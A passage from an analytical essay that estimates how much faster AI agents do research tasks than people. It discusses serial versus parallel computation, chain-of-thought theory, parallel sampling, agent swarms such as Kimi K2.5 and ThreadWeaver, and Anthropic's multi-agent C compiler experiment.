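Another of Anthropic's examples is harder to turn into a speed. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 software fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If Claude did all the work within that month, it was about 48 times as fast as a person. But the fixes are probably more like the easy Sudoku, with many parts that different agents can do at once, so the example is weak evidence of how fast one agent works.

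The other example is a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time. Assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week, that is ten agent hours for every human hour. The agents worked in parallel, and Anthropic does not say how many days the project took. A single agent running continuously would have needed 33 days.

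OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on tasks from the company's own researchers, grouped by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need. Like METR's horizons, these groups describe the tasks' difficulty, and OpenAI does not report how long the agents took.

| Task | Person's time | AI's running time | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, at the level people reach in eight hours (2024) | 8 hours | About 8 hours | About 1 |
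| Tasks in METR's tests | Varies | Varies | "Several times" |
| Anthropic's crashing training jobs | 2–3 days (estimate) | About 2 hours | 8–12 |
| Making Anthropic's training code four times faster | 4–8 hours | Not published | Unknown |
| OpenAI's longer research tasks | 4–8 hours (estimate) | Not published | Unknown |
| The five Erdős problems Astra solved | Unknown | 5–84 hours | Unknown |

The table has too little data to show whether the speed-up shrinks as tasks get harder. RE-Bench suggests that it shrank in 2024, but Anthropic's debugging job took a lot of human time and still had one of the highest speed-ups. A fair test would time people and one current model on the same tasks at several levels of difficulty.

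Failures are one reason to expect some shrinkage. METR's remark about speed applies when agents solve the task, and agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability *p*, that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and that someone can tell them apart. If the agent makes its attempts one after another, it needs 1/*p* of them on average, so

**average task speed-up = *p* × speed-up on a successful attempt**

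If an agent is ten times faster than a person when it succeeds, it is five times faster on average at its 50% time horizon, because it needs two attempts on average. If it succeeds on one attempt in twenty, it takes twice as long as the person on average. A company could avoid much of this delay by running the attempts in parallel.

The Erdős problems show why a long run is not necessarily slow. Astra's median solution took 15 and a half hours. That is 30 times faster than a mathematician who would need 465 hours, or almost 12 forty-hour weeks, and about five times faster than one who would need two weeks. Twelve weeks does not seem long for a problem worth a paper in a high-level journal, so a 30-fold speed-up is possible on the problems Astra solved. But the 84-hour run would be 30 times faster only if a mathematician needed more than a year of full-time work.

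### What fills the running time

An agent's running time includes writing tokens, waiting for tools, redoing failed work and waiting for people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI breaks down the time this way for the tasks above. Adamczewski and Bloom also report only a total for each run, but Epoch AI has published full transcripts of some attempts, which others could analyse.

The costs of the Erdős runs suggest that the three longest runs took so long because the model did more work, rather than because it waited for slow tools. Waiting for a program to finish adds hours to a run but no tokens, so a run that spent much longer waiting should cost less per hour. The three longest cost $15 to $16.50 per hour, close to the average for all 14 solutions. The evidence is indirect, since the cost also covers text the model reads, and the agent set-up varied between attempts.

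Even a precise running time leaves the length of the chain uncertain unless we also know how much of that time the model spent generating tokens. If a single agent wrote 50 tokens per second for a whole 15-hour run, it would produce 2.7 million tokens. If it spent half the time checking Lean code, it would produce 1.35 million. Doubling its token rate would save 7.5 hours in the first case and 3.75 hours in the second.

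Some reported time savings leave out the agent's running time. METR studied 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work without AI, and METR divided this by the time its staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

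METR measured staff time by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. If someone typed a request and left the agent running for two hours, only ten minutes counted. An agent could therefore work no faster than an engineer and still save a person most of the time a task would take them. The person with the largest saving also averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once. METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

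OpenAI reports a similar overall measure, with its research organisation using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. That is about 25 agent-hours per human working day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once.

Agents also have to wait for people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI does not say how long the agents waited for help. If an agent does six hours of human work in one hour, its speed-up is six, but a two-hour wait for a researcher would reduce that to two. Fully automated research would remove this delay only if the agents could solve the same problems without help.

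## Which reasoning steps have to come one after another?

Some problems have no known method for solving them quickly with any realistic number of processors, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But a model may write a long chain for a problem that could easily be split into parts and solved in parallel, so the length of a chain doesn't show how much of the work had to happen in order. Extra chips could have shortened Astra's long runs on the Erdős problems only if some steps did not need the results of earlier ones.

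### Adding and squaring

A single processor needs 1,023 additions, one after another, to add up 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, it takes ten rounds. In the first round, each processor adds two of the numbers, which leaves 512 sums. In the next, half of the processors add these sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains. With enough processors, a list of *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so doubling the length of the list adds one round.

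Problems that split up this well belong to a class that Stephen Cook named NC, for "Nick's class", after Nick Pippenger. A problem is in NC if the number of rounds grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*, while the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Without the limit on processors, the class would mean little, because a giant lookup table could hold the right output for every possible input, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. For a problem with 100 yes-or-no inputs, the table would need about 10³⁰ entries.

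Repeated squaring is much harder to split up. It involves squaring a number, dividing by a fixed number and keeping the remainder, then squaring the remainder, and so on. Starting from 3 and dividing by 55 each time gives 9, 26, 16 and 36. Each squaring needs the previous remainder. If the fixed number is very large and its prime factors are secret, no known method is much faster than doing the squarings one by one. Cryptographers use this to build puzzles that take a predictable time to solve.

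Someone who knows the prime factors of a fixed 2,048-bit number can replace a trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Knowing one more fact can therefore greatly shorten the computation needed to answer the same question.

The theory of hard-to-split problems starts from the class P, the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*. Some problems in P are "P-complete", meaning that a fast parallel method for any one of them would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the final output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. Each gate has to be evaluated after the gates that feed into it.

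Most computer scientists believe, but nobody has proved, that P contains problems outside NC. If it does, no P-complete problem is in NC. However, nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete. The case for treating it as serial is that people have looked for a faster method and not found one.

### What a chain of thought adds

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated the limit on how much sequential work a transformer's fixed layers can do in one pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they counted consecutive operations, each on at most two numbers. They found that one pass through the version with 27 billion weights contains at most 11,662 such operations in a row.

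A model can do a lot of serial work for one token, but the limit hardly changes as the problem gets bigger. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, whereas a chain of 10,000 tokens raises the limit to about 117 million operations.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve with chains of different lengths:

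- If the chain grows only as fast as log *n*, it adds little.
- If it grows in proportion to *n*, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- If it can grow as fast as any fixed power of *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

The last two results assume a slightly modified transformer with an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up earlier text. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

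In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain how a transformer can use chain of thought to evaluate a logic circuit. The model writes the output of one gate per token. For each gate, it looks up the values of the two gates that feed it and computes the result. The model can therefore evaluate a circuit of *T* gates in *T* tokens.

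Their proof also explains why very short chains add so little. A fixed-depth circuit can try every possible short chain at the same time and keep the one whose steps fit together. If each token has two possible values, there are 1,024 chains of ten tokens, which is manageable, but about 10³⁰ chains of a hundred tokens, which is too many to try at once.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on several tasks. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered without writing a chain were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while models that wrote one did well. In a version of repeated squaring with prime numbers below 1,000, even a one-layer model could succeed if it wrote a chain. Shallow models could add moderately long lists of numbers and take the remainder after division by 7 without a chain, because that task is easy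 to split into parts.

### Why a long chain may contain little serial work

Li and colleagues' construction uses one token for every gate, so the length of the chain reflects the total work, not the number of rounds. A model that adds 1,024 numbers by writing a running total needs at least 1,023 steps, though a group of processors could add them in ten rounds. In the rearrangement task, processors can likewise combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results.

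| Problem | Steps with one processor | Rounds with many processors |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 1,024 numbers | 1,023 | 10 |
| Combining 1,024 rearrangements of five objects | 1,023 | 10 |
| 1,024 squarings modulo a large number with unknown factors | 1,024 | No known method takes far fewer than 1,024 |

Researchers use "inherently serial" in two senses. Li and colleagues apply the term to the rearrangement task because, assuming a standard conjecture, a single pass cannot solve it for long lists. Liu and colleagues reserve it for problems outside NC, so they would classify the same task as parallel. Only Liu and colleagues' stricter definition implies that a laboratory with plenty of chips would still have to wait a long time.

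Models may need long chains even for problems that would take almost no time in parallel. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer in which only a fixed amount of information about the earlier text can reach each new token. They proved that it needs a chain at least proportional to the length of the input to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros. The same holds for finding three numbers in a list that satisfy a simple sum, and for checking whether a path connects two points in a network.

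Tomlinson and colleagues then gave these tasks to commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used a number of reasoning tokens that grew roughly in proportion to the input size, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. When they set the token budget too low, performance fell substantially.

A single chain may therefore have to be long, but the counting task is easy to split up. Ten copies of a model could each count a tenth of the string and then add their totals, which would take roughly a tenth of the time. A model that can run code could count the ones with a short program and write almost no reasoning.

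Tomlinson and colleagues also found a problem that needs far fewer tokens. In "pointer chasing", each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to look up. The reasoning chain has to grow only with the number of look-ups, which can be much smaller than the number of entries in the list.

Other simplified models of transformers give somewhat different results. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that transformers need a chain of thought even to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, while Tomlinson and colleagues' simplified transformer can do this without one. These results are therefore a better guide to how token use grows than to the exact number of tokens a commercial model needs.

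Training can also leave a chain longer than the problem requires. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to follow links from a starting point to the end of the right path. If training rewards only the final answer, the model can earn the same high reward by going straight along the path or by wandering for a long time before it answers.

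### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which rests on the unproved assumption that P contains problems outside NC. They propose four kinds of problem as inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting objects, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

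In the cellular automaton called Rule 110, a row of cells changes in steps, and eight simple rules decide whether each cell is next on or off, based on its current state and those of its neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A general shortcut for predicting its later states would therefore be a shortcut for computation in general. The same argument works for moving objects, because colliding billiard balls can also be arranged to act as a computer.

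The case for mathematical questions is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that a school arithmetic problem can be represented as a network in which some quantities depend on others, much like the circuit value problem. But a class of problems can be P-complete even if nearly all the examples people meet in practice are short. A problem about how many bottles of soda are left after a party, for example, has only a few steps.

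The general case can be misleading. For example, if a circuit's 1,024 gates form 32 layers of 32 gates, 32 processors can evaluate it in 32 rounds, one per layer. Only a circuit with many more layers could require close to 1,024 rounds.

Liu and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if its steps seem to form a long line, each depending on the one before, as in the circuit value problem. The rule can mislead, because a running total also looks like this even though its additions can be regrouped. A problem is inherently serial only if its steps can't be regrouped or skipped, and that is often hard to tell by looking at them.

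Research rarely needs the best possible answer, and accepting an approximate one often helps avoid the problem, but Liu and colleagues prove that it cannot always do so. In their example, an agent sees two circuits, chooses one and then picks gates from it. If every gate it picks outputs a 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked. Otherwise, it gets nothing. Assuming again that P is not all in NC, no fast parallel method can guarantee even 1% of the best possible reward in every case.

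They built this example to be hard, and describe ways around it. One is to spend a long time learning good decisions in advance and then compress them into a system that decides quickly, much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The serial work still has to happen once, but later users don't have to repeat it.

Liu and colleagues' other main theorem is about diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually correct it until it becomes an image or, in some systems, text. It shows that, under certain conditions, a fixed-depth circuit can solve any problem that a diffusion model can reliably solve, no matter how many corrections the model makes. Under those conditions, the corrections don't add serial computation the way a chain of thought does, even though they happen one after another.

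The theorem applies only if each correction comes from a network of fixed depth that has learned to remove noise accurately, and if the space of possible solutions does not gain dimensions as the problem grows. A diffusion model that writes longer reasoning for larger problems may not meet the last condition, so the theorem does not rule out serial reasoning by such a model. As practical evidence that the extra corrections add little, Liu and colleagues mention one diffusion language model that predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

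### How much of the chain does a model need?

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the effect of damaging a reasoning chain after a model has written it. They tested open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights on competition-style maths problems from the MATH-500 and AIME tests.

| Change to the finished chain | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove it | Falls by 52 to 82 percentage points |
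| Keep only the beginning | Depends on how often that part already states the answer |
| Shuffle the sentences | No harm |
| Shuffle the tokens | As harmful as removing the chain |

The first result shows that the models could not have answered most of these questions immediately. It doesn't show that they needed every token, because removing the chain removes the useful steps, the wasted ones and usually the answer itself. The sentence shuffle doesn't show that the model could have written the sentences in a different order, because the reasoning was already done before they were shuffled and the model only has to find the answer in the text.

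He and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements like those in Li and colleagues' tests. These models succeeded only if their chain had one step for each item in the list. Processors working in parallel could finish in far fewer rounds, but a single chain can't do this because it writes only one partial result at a time. The experiment measures how long a single chain has to be, which can be much longer than the problem's critical path.

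For real research tasks, the more useful experiment is to train a model to write less and see whether it still succeeds. Many published studies have done this, but according to Tomlinson and colleagues, they report savings as a fixed proportion, such as "30% shorter", on benchmarks whose problems don't range in size. The studies therefore don't show whether the saving would hold on a problem ten times as large.

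Even without a loss of accuracy, a 30% saving would be modest. A chain of 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second would take 23 minutes instead of 33. If the same problem takes a person an hour, the task speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 2.6. Tomlinson and colleagues think larger savings may be possible on their own tasks, because the models used many more tokens than the theory requires.

GPT-5.2's nearly ninefold reduction in reasoning relative to o4-mini was much larger. But the newer model may have known more or done more work in each pass, so o4-mini could not necessarily have skipped eight-ninths of its reasoning.

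### How much of AI research is serial?

Computer scientists have good reason to believe that some problems are inherently serial. Planning, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention as an example, is clearly relevant to research. But the theory does not show how much of AI research consists of such problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the general case and that parallel methods may handle most cases that come up in practice. They call for tests that vary the mix of serial and parallel computation on real tasks.

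He et al. make a related distinction between tasks where a fixed-depth circuit fails on certain inputs but gets almost all the others right, and tasks where it can do no better than guess on a typical input. A theorem about the hardest inputs doesn't show which kind a research task is, and nobody has determined this even for the competition problems in He et al.'s tests.

Researchers can also sometimes replace a problem that is too serial in its exact form with a coarser version that is still useful. A laboratory that wants to train models more cheaply, for example, needs only a method that beats its current one, not the best possible method. It can also use known results instead of deriving them again, just as someone who knows the prime factors can skip most of the squarings.

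In Anthropic's debugging example, Claude tested one setting at a time, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the tests had to run one after another. Several copies of Claude could have tested all the settings at once if a single setting caused the crashes and there were enough spare computers, but not if each test determined what to try next.

The task speed-up of 1.8 for a model that writes 100,000 tokens applies if every token is on the critical path. If only half of them are, and other copies write the rest at the same time, the speed-up can reach 3.6. If only a tenth are, it can reach 18. To find out which figure is realistic, someone would have to go through transcripts of research work, such as those Epoch AI has published, and record which steps used the results of earlier ones.

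## How far can parallel sampling replace longer thinking?

Parallel sampling means running several reasoning chains at once on one problem, then selecting or combining their results. If answers can be checked quickly, it saves most of the time a model would lose by failing and starting again. It does much less to shorten an attempt that succeeds. When researchers trained a model to split up its own reasoning on maths problems, the critical path became only about 13% shorter. Broad web searches are easier to divide, and a team of agents finished them 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent.

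### Voting, checking and searching

The simplest method is majority voting. The model answers the same question many times, and software returns the most common final answer. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread across dozens of different answers. A vote among 100 attempts will almost always succeed. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

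Voting also needs answers that can match, such as numbers. Two correct programs or proofs rarely have the same text.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* answers and a verifier picks one. The verifier can be a program that tests each answer or another model that scores it. Even if correct answers are rare, one among the *n* is enough as long as the verifier picks it.

Tree search uses a verifier on unfinished answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the software extends promising beginnings and drops the others before any reaches an answer. A model that writes a single chain can recover from an early misconception only by correcting itself later in that chain. Tree search wastes less work on dead ends, but the model still has to generate the successful branch one step at a time.

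### What extra attempts buy

Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. At 50 tokens per second, 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each take almost 56 hours one after another. A company with enough chips could run them all in parallel in 33 minutes.

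Running attempts in parallel therefore removes the delay caused by failed attempts. The agent in the earlier example succeeds on only one attempt in twenty, but is ten times faster than a person when it does. If it makes a hundred attempts at once, it will almost certainly finish ten times faster than a person.

Parallel sampling may even do slightly better, because the laboratory can stop at the first success. Astra's six proofs of Erdős problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, with an average of nearly 11. A laboratory that started all six together would have had a proof after five hours. This is only a rough illustration, since the testers varied the agent's set-up between attempts.

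The first chain to finish may also be more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains that a model wrote for the same question. The shortest used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than a randomly chosen one, and on maths benchmarks it was more accurate by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the test and the model. A very long chain is often a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. But less thinking isn't always better. On several competition problems, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the accuracy of the reasoning model R1 rose with chain length up to a point and then fell.

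Parallel attempts help less with a long series of dependent steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each needing the result of the one before, and the model gets each step right half the time. A single chain gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts (½¹⁰ is 1/1,024). If a verifier can check individual steps, the model can make eight tries at the first step, keep a correct one, make eight tries at the second, and so on. At least one of eight tries is correct 99.6% of the time, so the model completes all ten steps 96% of the time.

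| Method | Chance of success | Rounds, one after another | Steps written in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 chains, checked only at the end | 62% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Eight tries at each step, with every step checked | 96% | 10 | 80 |
| One agent that repeats each step until it passes the check | Almost 100% | 20 on average | 20 on average |

Succeeding takes far less computation when every step is checked than when whole chains are sampled, but none of the methods takes fewer than ten rounds. Running eight tries at a time only halves the wait compared with the single agent in the last row. If each step worked one time in ten, the single agent would need 100 tries on average, and enough parallel tries could cut this to ten rounds. Parallel sampling thus saves the most time when the model fails often and less as models become more reliable, because it is better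 at making up for failed tries than at shortening the chain of steps.

### Long chains against many short ones

Researchers have compared parallel sampling with longer thinking since 2024, and the results depend heavily on the task and on how they pick the final answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) argues that the earlier comparisons still do not tell a user which method to choose for a given kind of work.

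The case for many attempts began with *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt worked for 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing every bug, 14 independent attempts would have fixed 91% of them. The actual share was lower because the model had a good chance on the easy bugs and almost none on the hard ones, where another hundred attempts added little. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally. Once the easy problems run out, each further problem often takes exponentially more computing power, so parallel methods level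 off at any practical computing budget. Further progress then requires more work on each answer.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared search, guided by a verifier that scores individual steps, with having the model adapt its answer to the question. The better method depended on how hard the question was. Choosing the method by difficulty used computing power more than four times as efficiently as best-of-n. A small model could then outperform one 14 times larger for the same total computation, but only on questions it already sometimes got right.

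Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested longer thinking. When their model, s1-32B, was about to stop reasoning, the software could suppress the stop and add the word "Wait", which made the model continue. Its score on the AIME competition rose as it thought for longer, then levelled off after about six of these extensions. Suppressing the stop too often could trap the model in a loop.

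Muennighoff and colleagues also had the ordinary model from which they built s1-32B vote on its answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same experiment, reports that this model could not catch up with s1-32B even with 64 votes per question. The team concludes that sequential thinking is more effective. But s1-32B had also been trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning, and the voting model had not, so part of its lead may come from the training.

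*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It had two reasoning models, QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, either revise an answer up to 40 times or write 10 separate answers. For the same number of tokens, separate answers were much more likely to include a correct one. Two differences help to explain the disagreement. First, this paper counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, which assumes a perfect verifier that the voting in s1 did not have. Second, prompting a model to revise a finished answer is a weak form of sequential thinking, since the model may repeat its first mistake.

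#### When short chains are too short

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) looked for problems where one long chain performs as well as a huge number of short ones. In their task, a model is given a list of links between points and must decide which of two end points connects to a given start. The links form two separate networks and appear in random order, so the model has to trace a route.

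In the simplest version, each network is a single path. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that if each reasoning step can look up only the neighbours of one point, a chain too short to cover about half the path is right exactly half the time. Voting among any number of these chains does not help, because their answers amount to random guesses.

A harder version has a series of junctions, each with a short and a long route to the next. A chain with a small budget can reach the end only by guessing the short route at most junctions. Under a slightly stricter assumption about what the chain can look up, the paper proves that one chain almost always succeeds if its budget is slightly more than twice the length of the shortest route and there are many junctions. If the budget is slightly less than one and a half times that length, the chain is right only slightly more than half the time, and the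 number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

A similar pattern appeared in real models, both a small transformer trained on the task and a 32-billion-weight version of R1. Over some range of budgets, a slightly shorter chain needed many more samples to reach the same accuracy.

This is good evidence against independent sampling as a substitute for depth, but it doesn't show that the task is inherently serial. Processors can trace a path of 1,024 links in about ten rounds by combining their results in pairs, as they can when adding numbers. Independent chains can't do this because they don't share partial results.

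#### When short chains are long enough

Models think longer than many benchmark problems require. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made the same 32-billion-weight version of R1 skip its reasoning. They filled the thinking section of its reply with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to writing a solution. It could still work through steps in the solution, but it did not explore alternatives first.

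With a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on a 2023 American school maths competition without thinking and 28.9% with thinking, because the limit cut much of the thinking short. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt. But with two or more attempts per problem, the model was again more likely to produce at least one correct answer without thinking.

On formal proofs, which a computer can check, parallel attempts without thinking did better than attempts with thinking, and took a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens. On Olympiad maths problems with no verifier, Ma and colleagues selected answers from attempts without thinking by the model's confidence. This was slightly more accurate than thinking and took a ninth of the time.

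A ninefold saving would raise the task speed-up in the running example from 1.8 to 16. But the saving depends on short attempts having a reasonable chance of success, as they did on these competition problems. On Mirtaheri and colleagues' networks, chains below a certain length had no chance. A laboratory would need to know which of these cases its research problems resemble, and the benchmarks can't show this.

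The answer can also depend on whether researchers compare methods using equal tokens or equal time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested s1.1-32B, a later version of the s1 model, on MATH-500. Longer chains were more accurate than majority voting for a fixed number of tokens, but voting was more accurate for a fixed amount of time and reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. The fixed-time result matters more to a laboratory with plenty of chips and little time, though the longest chains in this test were only 8,192 tokens.

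### Models that split their own reasoning

Independent chains repeat a lot of work because each starts from the beginning. Researchers have therefore trained models to divide a problem into parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model one command to start several child threads and another to collect their results. They first trained it from scratch on examples that used the commands, then used reinforcement learning to teach it when splitting was worthwhile. *Multiverse* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on existing chains of thought, which software had rewritten so that each parallel part made sense by itself.

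*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete measurements. Its model, based on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-8B, reasons normally until it finds independent parts, then writes a numbered outline of them. The software starts one thread for each part, and each thread runs without access to the others' text. When all the threads have finished, the software joins their text and the model continues from there.

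To train it, Lian and colleagues used GPT-5 to find parts of Qwen3-8B's old chains that could have run in parallel. They got 959 good examples from 53,000 chains. They then trained the model on 17,491 of its own correct solutions, and after that with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for keeping tokens off the critical path. They kept the bonus small so that the model would not sacrifice accuracy for speed.

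They compared it with a version of Qwen3-8B that had the same reinforcement learning but reasoned in a single chain:

| Test | Accuracy, single chain | Accuracy, split | Critical path, single chain | Critical path, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19,400 tokens | 16,900 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24,600 | 24,000 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10,600 | 7,300 |
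| Average of six maths tests | 72.2% | 71.9% | 15,100 | 13,200 |

The average critical path shrank by a factor of 1.14. On AIME 2024, the model wrote 21,100 tokens, about 9% more than the single chain, and 80% of them were still on the critical path. On one Minerva problem, though, the critical path shrank by a factor of 3.56, while some problems in other tests took slightly longer than before.

In a separate test on 50 problems, the average time fell from 162 seconds on one chip to 142 seconds on four. Lian and colleagues attribute the limit to Amdahl's law, along with uneven threads and the extra work of coordinating them.

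A gain of 1.14 would raise the task speed-up in the running example from 1.8 to about 2.1. With better training, a model may well be able to split more of its reasoning into parallel threads. The model tested here was small, its threads could not start threads of their own, and it was trained on chains that a model had originally written in sequence. It still improved on *Multiverse*, which solved at most 53.8% of the AIME 2024 problems and kept only about 15% of its tokens off the critical path, according to figures Lian and colleagues cite.

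Searching the web for many separate facts is much easier to divide. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can direct an "agent swarm". A main agent divides a task, starts subagents for the parts and decides what to do with their results. Moonshot changed only the main agent during training, so that it was clear which agent had caused an improvement.

Moonshot measured time in "critical steps". For each stage of a task, it adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

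**critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + most steps taken by any one subagent)**

If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in total. Starting a fourth subagent would shorten the stage only if it took over some of the slowest subagent's 30 steps.

During training, the main agent sometimes fell back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". A reward for starting subagents countered this but created an incentive to start them needlessly, so Moonshot also rewarded subagents for finishing their parts. It gradually reduced both rewards to zero, so that by the end of training it rewarded only success on the task.

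On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm needed at most a third of a single agent's time to reach the same score, and sometimes less than a quarter. The saving grew with the target score. When the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's rose by a factor of about 2.7. The swarm's best score was also higher, at 79.0% compared with 72.7%.

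These are the company's own figures. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. Kimi's website also claims an 80% cut in running time in internal evaluations, which would be a fivefold speed-up. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says a later version can direct up to 300 subagents, but gives the same 3- to 4.5-fold saving on large searches.

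Running more agents doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) had several models direct swarms of subagents and measured how many ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the main agent avoided repeated work and needless waiting.

*AI 2027* assumes that four or more AI copies working in parallel can share the work of one sped-up coder. Kimi's swarm shows that this is possible for broad searches, but ThreadWeaver fell far short of it on maths.

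### Teams of agents on one project

Software projects can be split into more parts than a maths problem can. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

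Nobody directed the agents. Each one chose a task and claimed it by creating a file in a shared folder, so the others would choose something else. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and started again.

At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task". All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

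Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler already known to work. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which were the majority, with GCC. If the kernel failed, the fault probably lay in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. Each agent could then look for bugs in a different set of files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding those took further tests.

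The kernel bugs were independent, but the task looked serial until Carlini found a better way to check it, because the first bug hid the rest. Some research problems may also look serial only because nobody has built a test that separates their parts.

The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or about 8.75 million each. At 50 tokens per second, each agent's share would take two days to write, while one agent would have needed 32 days to write all 140 million. The project took two weeks, so even within a team, token rate may not have been the main limit. The rest of the time included reading 2 billion tokens, running tests and merging changes, and perhaps periods when the agents were not running. Carlini found that Claude would spend hours on tests if left alone, so he added an option to run just 1% or 10% of them.

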